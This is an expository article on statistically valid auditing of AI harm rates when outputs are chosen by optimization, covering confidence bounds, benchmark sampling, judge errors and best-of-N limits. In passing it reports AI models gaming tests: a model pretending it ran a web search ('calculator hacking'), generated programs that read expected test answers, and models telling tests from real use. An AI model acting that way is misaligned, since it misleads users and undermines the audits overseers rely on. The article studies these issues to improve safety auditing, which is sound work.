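# Statistically valid auditing of behavior selected by optimization

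## What is an audit of selected behavior?

An audit of an AI system is a check, often by someone other than the developer, on whether the system's behavior follows stated rules. Many audits work like opinion polls, in that the auditor samples outputs at random, decides which are harmful and estimates how common harm is among all outputs. That estimate needs care when the outputs people see were not drawn at random. A system may generate many answers and return the best-scoring one, a developer may train many models and release the best-scoring one, and testers may report the worst failures they could provoke. Selection means any such choice of items by a score, and an audit of selected behavior examines what was chosen.

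Suppose a coding assistant writes 100 programs for each request, runs them all against a set of tests and returns the one that passes the most. If it answers 10,000 requests in a month, it writes a million programs, and its users see 10,000 of them. An auditor must say how often the returned program is harmful. Similar systems are in use. CodeMonkeys, described by the university research group Stanford Scaling Intelligence, drafts ten candidate fixes for a software problem, keeps the three that pass the most tests and then runs a further step to choose one. OpenAI's *Command line options*, a reference page for the coding assistant Codex, lists a setting that makes the assistant attempt a task up to four times. The page labels this "best-of-N", the general term for generating N outputs and returning the one with the highest score.

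### Harm rates and random samples

The auditor must first define the target population, the full set of outputs, prompts or systems that the audit will draw a conclusion about. Here it is the 10,000 returned programs, not the other 990,000. The harm rate is the share of outputs in that population that break a stated rule, such as a rule against sending a user's data anywhere the request did not mention. A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether a program breaks the rule. The number of tests passed is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the quality users want, which is a program that works. These tests may not detect a data leak, so the program that passes the most tests can still break the rule.

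Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a system's measured harm rate depends on the system and also on how the testers try to elicit harm, which threats they have in mind, how they sample and how they score. For the same model, a judge who flags borderline cases will report a higher rate than one who doesn't.

To take a random sample, the auditor picks items from the target population by chance, with a known probability for each. Suppose every returned program has the same chance of being picked, and the judge finds that six of 300 sampled programs are harmful. The estimated rate of harmful programs is 2%. Another sample of 300 would probably give a slightly different count, so the auditor also reports a range, here roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which means that the method used to calculate it gives ranges containing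 the true rate in at least 95% of repeated audits.

### The rule of three

Audits of rare harms often turn up nothing, and zero harmful programs in 300 does not put the harm rate at zero. If the true rate is p, then n independent draws all come up clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean sample becomes a one-in-twenty accident:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

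For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n random draws contain no harmful item, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 300 clean programs give an upper limit of 1%, and 3,000 give an upper limit of 0.1%.

The rule comes from medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They credit the rule to Hanley and recommend it for samples larger than 30. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI tests. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the exact upper limit on the rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about one in 174, and the rule gives 0.58%.

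The limit applies only to the population the auditor sampled from. Kaur notes that a clean result on one distribution of prompts does not bound the harm rate on another unless the auditor can defend an assumption that links the two. In the coding case, an auditor might be tempted to sample from the million programs that the assistant wrote. A sample of 300 would include only about three that users saw, so even if none of the 300 were harmful, the harm rate of returned programs would remain almost entirely unknown.

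### Three selectors

In the coding example, the system itself selects, as a search engine does when it scores thousands of pages and displays ten. Reinforcement learning builds the selection into the model's weights by training the model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Evolutionary search repeatedly keeps the best-scoring candidates, varies them and scores the variants. These methods leave the auditor with different records. Under best-of-N, the auditor can compare each selected output with the 99 rejected ones, provided the company keeps them. After reinforcement learning, there may be no rejected outputs on file, and the nearest comparison is the model as it was before training.

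When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it published success rates with and without selection among the model's attempts. The model solved 77.2% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, averaged over ten trials. In a second setup, the company sampled several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke the visible tests and used a scoring model to pick from the rest. This raised the success rate to 82.0%. Selection can also raise or lower a harm rate, which these figures don't measure.

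Developers select behavior when they build several models, or write several prompts for one model, and ship whichever scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard whose users vote between two anonymous answers. Its operators let some companies test variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To find out what chance alone could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. Some of them work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked in between. A developer who reports only the higher score benefits from luck. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which an item chosen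 for an extreme measured score tends to have a less extreme true value. An outside auditor often cannot correct for this, because the developer has kept the number of variants private.

The auditor also selects behavior whenever the audit is a search for failures. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) presents an automated pipeline that optimizes both the prompts it sends and the replies it elicits from the model. Its rationale is that developers gain more from concrete failures than from an estimate of how often failures occur, since they can diagnose the cause of a failure and use the example in training. That seems right, but ten failures from such a search do not establish a harm rate, because the search targeted behavior that was likely to fail. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous reply, has run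 one trial, not a hundred, so using n = 100 in the rule of three would badly overstate the evidence.

One product can undergo all these kinds of selection. A company might release the best of 27 models, the model might return the best of 100 programs, and a red team (testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave) might publish the worst behavior it provoked.

### Four quantities in one data set

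Suppose the judge marks every program for 1,000 of the month's requests as harmful or harmless, including those that were not selected. An auditor could use the resulting table of 100,000 verdicts to estimate any of four quantities. The counts below are also invented.

| Quantity | What the average covers | What the verdicts offer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of ordinary outputs | Every program the assistant writes, before selection | 1,000 harmful out of 100,000, or 1% |
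| Harm rate of selected outputs | The programs the assistant returns | 30 harmful out of 1,000, or 3% |
| True harm rate of one chosen item | Every use of one returned program, such as a billing script that a customer runs each night | One verdict on that script |
| Expected harm of the selection procedure when it is run again | All the winners that new rounds of writing and testing might produce | 1,000 past rounds, one for each request |

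All four are legitimate, and different people need different ones. A researcher who wants to know whether selection made matters worse needs the ordinary rate for comparison. The 3% is the rate that users as a group experience. Neither number helps the customer with the billing script much, since that script may be flawless or may leak data every time an invoice contains a foreign address, and only further runs on varied invoices would show which. A company deciding whether to keep the selection step should care about future winners.

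In this example, the harm rate of selected outputs also estimates the procedure's expected harm, because each returned program comes from a separate run. The rate is not a reliable estimate of expected harm next month if the requests change, or of expected harm on the billing request alone, for which the procedure has run only once.

The harm rate of a chosen item and the expected harm of the procedure are the easiest pair to confuse, and statisticians have made a similar mistake with cross-validation. Cross-validation estimates how often a predictive model errs by repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the result is a better estimate of the average error of models that the same procedure would fit to fresh data sets than of the error of the model fitted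 to the data at hand. That average suits a researcher comparing methods, but someone deploying a specific model mostly wants to know that model's error.

*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for clinical trials. Someone who asks how well drug A works because it won the trial needs an interval that is reliable given that drug A won. An interval that is reliable on average over all possible winners may be enough for someone who asks whether the winning treatment, whichever it is, has changed in efficacy, but it is not guaranteed to be reliable in the cases where drug A wins.

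### Naming the quantity

If a report gives "the harm rate" without specifying which one, readers have to guess which one it means, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Both can be estimated from the same answers, but the uncertainty is larger for the wider universe because the benchmark's questions are only a sample from it. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe.

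Sometimes readers cannot calculate the rate they want from the published numbers. Kaur gives an example from the documentation of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Four of 328 test prompts drew a response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

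The appropriate statistical method also depends on which quantity the auditor wants to estimate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studied experiments in which a company tries several options on its customers and adopts the winner. It distinguishes three targets: an accurate estimate of how the adopted option will perform, an accurate estimate of how the truly best option would have performed, and the loss from adopting the wrong one. In the paper's simulations, no method was best on every target, and some that did well on one did poorly on another. An auditor therefore needs to choose a quantity before choosing a correction.

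### Many outputs or a single artifact

For the coding assistant, the right population is the 10,000 programs the company returns each month. If the auditor draws 300 of them at random and all are clean, the rule of three puts the harm rate among the 10,000 below about 1%. The auditor does not need to understand how the selection works or what the proxy score rewards, because the sample is drawn from programs that have already been selected.

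That approach fails when selection yields a single artifact, as when a company trains 27 models and releases the best. The auditor can still estimate the released model's harm rate by drawing user prompts at random and judging its answers, but cannot sample the models that the company might have released instead. The release is one draw from the procedure, and with n = 1 the equation behind the rule of three gives p = 0.95. If the model passes as safe, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the procedure would produce an unsafe model less than 95% of the time, which is almost no assurance. A tighter bound would require the company to repeat both training and selection many times, at a cost that few would accept.

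Some artifacts have no range of behavior to sample. A contract, or a plan that an AI agent will carry out once, either breaks the rule or doesn't, so its harm rate is 0 or 1. The auditor has to inspect the artifact itself, and the harm rate among previously selected artifacts is useful mainly for deciding how thorough the inspection should be.

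## What does an audit of a random sample establish?

A random-sample audit gives a reliable range for the harm rate only if every item in the target population had a known, nonzero chance of selection (its inclusion probability). Statisticians call such a sample a probability sample. Many AI evaluations report a percentage without using a probability sample.

### Benchmarks and samples of real traffic

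A fixed benchmark is a set of prompts that evaluators give to every model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks the designers had defined in advance, and that 79% rely mainly on the share of prompts a model passes or fails. Designers write or collect the prompts, so a real user's request has no known chance of being among them. A benchmark is therefore not a probability sample of use, and a 4% failure rate on it applies only to those prompts. Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

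Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were closer to each other (0.18) than to the real queries (0.057). The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intend, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this.

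Developers can sample the traffic itself. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (June 2026), describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers drew user messages from past ChatGPT conversations, giving each eligible message the same chance of selection. An unreleased model wrote the next reply, and a second model graded it. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It excludes users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, temporary chats, employees, business and programming products, and conversations with attached files. The result is a probability sample of the remaining traffic. It can't bound the harm rate among the excluded conversations, because they had no chance of being selected.

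Drawing prompts at random also does not guarantee realistic replies. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the rates they measured after release. One behavior they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and measured 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live product.

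Outside auditors rarely have such traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users volunteered their chats in return for free access. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random and had recent OpenAI models write new final replies. This gave them a probability sample of WildChat, but not of current ChatGPT use. The rates of behavior they measured were typically within a factor of about three of those in OpenAI's own traffic, but the gap was much larger for behavior that depends on tools and long tasks. Only OpenAI could make this comparison, because it required the company's private data.

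Some reviews of real traffic deliberately use non-random samples. For example, OpenAI has AI judges pick out conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to violate the company's rules for its models, so their violation rate overstates the rate in all traffic.

Replayed traffic is also less likely than benchmarks to be recognized as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 99% to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. Every calculation below depends on the assumption that a system's sampled behavior represents its behavior in use, which fails if the system behaves differently when tested.

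### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal.

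The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. The first audited period begins four months after the company receives notice, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that date. For ChatGPT, that period starts around the end of 2026. Auditors may rely on samples, but they must make the sample representative, choose its size and method without interference from the company, and justify the size and method in the report. The Commission adds in its explanatory text that where a service personalizes what people see, auditors should sample from the different groups this creates, or state and defend the margin of error. The regulation does not require a probability sample, so an auditor could hand-pick items that look representative, and the results would not support a confidence interval.

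*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes three suitable sampling designs. In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. An auditor can instead make the chance proportional to some measure of size, such as how many people saw a post. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups, samples each separately and combines the results, weighting each group by its size. All three produce probability samples, provided the auditor records each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. The paper also distinguishes samples of content taken before moderation from samples taken after it. Only the later sample shows what users see, just as only the returned programs matter to users of the coding assistant.

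The first round of audit reports, from 2024, varied widely in how they sampled. KPMG mostly selected items at random. Deloitte mixed statistical sampling with selection by judgment and did not say when it used each. Holistic AI, which audited Wikimedia, used no statistical sampling. EY described its samples as statistical and typically tested 25 items when the population exceeded 250. If 25 items drawn at random from a large population all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 11%. A sample of 25 may be enough to check that a company usually answers complaints on time, but it is far too small to check for a harm that affects one reply in a thousand.

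Sample size may matter more to such audits than access to a model's internal workings, which auditors often ask for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. A harm rate is also an average, so something similar probably holds for it. Access was decisive, however, for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answers.

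### The evidence in a clean result

The rule of three turns a clean result into an upper limit on the harm rate. Kaur asks how far the same result should change an auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor is weighing two possibilities, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For n independent prompts,

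Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

The auditor multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is no evidence either way. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds.

If a system's harm rate is 1%, an audit of 520 random prompts, the size of AdvBench, would find no harmful outputs 0.54% of the time. At half that rate, the audit would be clean 7.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.073, so a clean audit provides about 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate. An auditor who began with even odds between the two rates should now give the higher one a probability of only 7%. For harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the probabilities of a clean audit are 59% and 77%. The ratio is 0.77, or 0.38 bits, and the same auditor would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

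| Higher harm rate | Chance of a clean result at this rate | Chance at half this rate | Evidence from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54% | 7.4% | 3.8 bits | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.38 bits | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.04 bits | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.004 bits | 460,514 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n. To bring the ratio down to a target τ, the auditor needs

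n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)] ≈ −2 ln τ / p.

Kaur derives the target, τ, from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the auditor starts at even odds, then τ should be 0.01. Meeting that target takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate and 92,097 at 0.01%.

The formula also gives the rate below which no benchmark an evaluator can run is informative. If the evaluator can run at most N prompts, this limit is p ≈ −2 ln τ / N. Kaur sets N at 100,000 and requires only that a clean result halve the odds (τ = 0.5), which gives a limit of about 0.0014%, or one harmful output in 72,000. She argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

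Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security vendor's laboratory, and a vendor could gain from a finding that benchmarks fall short. Her figures follow from her formulas, but they depend on two choices. The first is the comparison with half the harm rate. Against a system with almost no harm, 520 clean prompts at 0.1% carry 0.75 bits, twice as much. The second is the budget. Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 items of GPT-5.4's traffic, and with that many independent trials the limit falls to roughly one in 500,000. A developer with automated grading can therefore study rarer harms than Kaur's limit suggests, if the grader is accurate enough.

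### One failure against a clean sheet

If exactly one of the n prompts produces a harmful output, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of p over a rate of p/2 is 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^(n − 1). With 520 prompts, one harmful output provides more evidence than a clean result when p is below about 0.133%. At p = 0.1%, one harmful output provides 0.63 bits of evidence and a clean result provides 0.38. As p falls further, the evidence from one harmful output approaches one bit and the evidence from a clean result approaches zero.

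Kaur describes the clean result as the stronger evidence at harm rates above 0.133%, "outweighing a single reproduced failure". The numbers are right, but "outweighing" suggests that the two results support opposite conclusions, when they often support the same one. An auditor should expect about five failures in 520 prompts at a 1% harm rate, and two or three at half that rate, so seeing just one favors the lower rate. Kaur acknowledges this reversal, which happens at about 0.27%. Above that point, a single failure is mildly reassuring about the rate, though less so than a clean result.

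A reproduced failure shows that the system can produce the harm, a possibility that no number of clean results can rule out.

### When a failed search is informative

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to deliberate searches for failures by counting each complete search as one trial. Let q₁ be the probability that a search finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptably safe system. If none of n independent searches finds a failure, the ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

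Suppose a team's search succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed search then gives a likelihood ratio of 1/9, or 3.2 bits of evidence that the system is safe. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. If the search instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, five failed searches together provide only 2.9 bits. If it is equally likely to succeed against safe and unsafe systems, it provides no evidence about whether a system is safe, however often it succeeds.

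To be informative, a search therefore needs more than a high attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce harm). The team also has to run it on systems it knows are unsafe and on systems it knows are acceptable. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability but almost never report how often their searches succeed against these models. The success rate on acceptable systems is even harder to establish, because someone must first show that the systems are acceptable.

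### Errors by the judge

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. When harm is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It therefore flags 1,089 outputs, or about 1.1% of the total, and only about 8% of those are harmful. An auditor who reported the flag rate as the harm rate would overstate harm by a factor of about eleven.

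If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, the correction is simple:

harm rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In this example, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. It removes the bias on average but makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.12 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself and nearly four times the standard error with a perfect judge.

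The correction is also very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the auditor assumes 1% but the true rate is 1.1%, the corrected harm rate is 0.21%, about double the true harm rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.9%, the corrected harm rate is slightly below zero. To estimate a 1% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor would have to run the judge on about 38,000 outputs known to be harmless. Having people check the flagged outputs is usually cheaper. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful outputs that the judge missed.

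Williams and colleagues report uncorrected rates and describe their graders as "validated but may be imperfect". After release, the self-harm grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Its false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that, or it would have flagged more, so it is far more selective than the judge in the example. Yet a false-alarm rate of two in 100,000 would make more than half of the flags false. The agreement between forecast and measured rates doesn't show how many flags are false, because the same graders produced both.

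### Weighting by how common each request is

A benchmark may give equal space to requests that are very unequal in real use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by the share of real requests that belong to it. Adding the products gives an overall rate:

overall rate = (share₁ × failure rate₁) + (share₂ × failure rate₂) + …

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark, and the shares of requests come from WildChat. A failure here means that the model did not refuse.

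| Category | Benchmark requests not refused | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

Sexual requests account for most of the expected failures because they are so much more common, even though the model looks weakest on violence. Yu and colleagues print the opposite order, with about 1,150 expected failures for violence and 120 for sexual content, but multiplying their inputs gives the figures above.

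The weighting assumes that benchmark prompts are as likely to cause a failure as real requests in the same category. This is doubtful because designers often choose prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI has a set of hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, while Williams and colleagues measured harassment in only 63.4 of every 100,000 replies in use. Hard prompts can also understate the failure rate. The model failed none of those about non-violent wrongdoing, yet the graders flagged 11.4 replies per 100,000 for it after release. To weight these results properly, an auditor would need to know how common prompts of the same difficulty are in real use, and few benchmarks include that information.

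### Near-duplicate prompts

Benchmark designers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the next, so the second answer adds little information. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. For groups of m similar prompts, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ measures how strongly the verdicts within a group agree. At ρ = 0 the prompts are independent, and at ρ = 1 each group counts as a single prompt.

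Even weak agreement within groups greatly reduces the information in a sample. With ρ = 0.1, 520 prompts in groups of ten carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and in groups of 25, about as much as 153. With groups of 25, a clean result would put the upper limit on the harm rate near 2%, compared with 0.57% for 520 independent prompts. Kaur cautions that using the effective sample size in the usual formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly. The same problem arises in real traffic when a sample includes several messages from one conversation, or many from one heavy user.

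## How far can selection raise the rate of harm?

An audit of ordinary outputs, the ones a system writes before selection, also limits the harm rate of the outputs it returns, but the limit is often too loose to reassure anyone. Under best-of-N, a system can return a harmful output only if at least one of its N candidates is harmful. If each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, then all N are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

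harm rate of returned outputs ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

This limit holds for any proxy score, however poorly it tracks quality. The simpler limit, Np, is the sum of the N outputs' chances of harm, and it holds even if the outputs are not independent.

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 programs at random from everything the coding assistant writes, and the judge finds all of them harmless. By the rule of three, p is below about 0.1%. Up to 9.5% of the returned programs could still be harmful if the assistant returns the best of 100, and up to 63% if it returns the best of 1,000.

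Some requests are more likely than others to lead to harm. The limit still holds if p is the average over all requests, but selection can raise the rate less when a few requests account for most of the harm. In an extreme case, one request in a thousand always leads to harmful programs and the others never do. Then 0.1% of both ordinary and returned programs are harmful, whatever N is.

### When selection raises or lowers harm

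The harm rate reaches the limit when every request carries the same risk and every harmful output scores higher than every harmless one. Selection then picks a harmful program if even one of the 100 is harmful. A coding assistant could come close to this if some programs cheat by reading the expected answers from the test files, and so pass more tests than any program that doesn't.

Selection leaves the harm rate unchanged when the score is unrelated to harm, for instance when programs that leak data pass exactly as many tests as programs that don't. It lowers the rate when harmful outputs tend to score worse. If every harmful output scores below every harmless one, the system returns a harmful output only when all N candidates are harmful, which has probability p^N. With p = 1% and two candidates, the harm rate of returned outputs could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.99%. An audit of ordinary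 outputs cannot narrow this range unless it also examines how the scores relate to harm.

None of this depends on noise in the scores. A score can be perfectly repeatable and still favor harmful outputs.

### Limits for other selectors

A similar limit applies to many other selection methods. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-N returns a particular output y, assuming no ties:

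P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Here F(y) is the probability that an ordinary output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The system returns y when all N candidates score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, which has probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. The probability that a single try produces y is F(y) − F⁻(y). Since a^N − b^N is at most N(a − b) for probabilities a ≥ b, best-of-N returns any given output at most N times as often as ordinary generation does.

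The ratio between these two frequencies is the density ratio. If a selector's density ratio never exceeds R, then adding up the probabilities of all the harmful outputs gives

harm rate of selected outputs ≤ R × p.

If a selector chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of outputs, R is 1/q, so the harm rate is at most p/q. Jessica Taylor called this kind of selector a quantilizer and proposed it as a safer alternative to always taking the highest-scoring action (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formally defines the quantilizer and gives a short proof that it chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the original distribution does.

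| Selection method | Highest possible harm rate if p = 0.1% | Clean ordinary outputs needed to keep the selected harm rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.4% | about 1,200 |
| Best of 10 | 1% | about 3,000 |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | about 300,000 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1% | about 3,000 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 10% | about 30,000 |

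An audit of ordinary outputs may be good enough for an assistant that makes four attempts, the setting OpenAI offers in Codex, but it rarely is at N = 1,000.

The density ratio compounds when a system selects repeatedly. An agent that chooses from the top 10% of actions at each of three steps can make a particular three-step sequence up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

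Researchers often measure the effect of selection by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from ordinary generation, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the selected outputs. Many papers gave this divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N, but Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. KL divergence is also a poor guide to rare harm. At N = 100 the formula gives about 3.6. If an auditor knew only that figure and the harm rate before selection, p = 0.1%, the harm rate of returned outputs could be as high as 62%. Counting candidates gives a limit of 9.5%, the probability that at least one of the 100 is harmful.

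Some selectors have no maximum density ratio. Carey proves that if a strategy can take an action the original distribution never takes, its worst possible loss is unlimited. Reinforcement learning can have this effect in practice, because a trained model may often write outputs that the untrained model almost never wrote. An audit of the untrained model then provides little evidence about the trained one.

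### Safety filters and the outputs they miss

Developers can try to solve the problem by filtering out harmful candidates before selection. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a system that generates N responses, discards those a safety model classifies as unsafe, and returns the remaining response that a reward model scores highest. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns an unsafe response that passed the filter. How often this happens depends on how many unsafe responses the filter misses and how often the reward model scores one of them highest.

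To describe the contest, they compare the upper ends, or tails, of two score distributions. Let A(t) be the probability that a single new response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe response. Among N responses, the expected numbers above t are N·A(t) safe ones and N·B(t) unsafe ones. Suppose that, as N grows, one can keep raising t so that

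N·A(t) → 0 while N·B(t) → ∞.

If unsafe responses dominate at the highest scores, the probability of returning one approaches 1 as N grows. For example, if 1% of responses are unsafe and pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the system returns an unsafe one at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

The condition holds whenever the reward model's errors vary more among unsafe responses than safe ones, provided the errors are normally distributed in both groups and true quality has a limited range. This is true even if unsafe responses score no higher on average.

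A low average error doesn't prevent safety hacking either. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a model that gives one unsafe response with probability ε and one safe response otherwise. The filter passes both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. The average errors of the filter and the reward model (as root mean squares) are proportional to √ε, so they approach zero as ε does. Yet the system returns the unsafe response whenever it is among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. That probability reaches 95% with about 3/ε candidates.

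A better filter still helps if N stays fixed. With N at 100, reducing ε to one in 100,000 limits the rate of safety hacking to 0.1%. The result should concern developers who increase N as fast as their filters improve.

### Limiting how strongly the system selects

Wachi and colleagues also derive a limit that doesn't grow with N, provided the system does not concentrate too heavily on a few responses. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter. Let χ², the chi-squared divergence, be the average value of (density ratio − 1)² over the responses that pass. Then

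|P(returned response is unsafe) − κ| ≤ √(χ² × κ(1 − κ)).

If κ = 1% and χ² = 1, at most about 11% of returned responses are unsafe. For rare harms, this chi-squared limit is weaker than one based on the largest density ratio, because it shrinks with the square root of κ instead of with κ itself. For example, if a system picks the best of 100 responses that passed the filter, χ² is about 49. With κ = 0.1%, the chi-squared limit is then 22%, while a limit based on the chance that at least one of the 100 candidates is unsafe is 9.5%.

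They use the result to design a more cautious selector. It draws at random from the responses that pass the filter, giving more weight to higher rewards but capping how much any reward can count. They first tested it in a simulation where 39% of responses were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The unsafe responses had lower true quality, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as spread out. Ordinary best-of-N returned an unsafe response 2.3% of the time at N = 1 and 99.96% of the time at N = 8,192. The cautious selector kept this rate between 1.5% and 2.4%.

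A control run confirmed that a large N isn't dangerous in itself. When the errors had the same spread in both groups, selection favored the safe responses because of their higher quality, and safety hacking disappeared by N = 32.

### Results with language models

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write 256 responses to each. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the rest. The judge was a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which can also make mistakes.

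As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that the judge called unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. The general limit at N = 256 was almost 100%.

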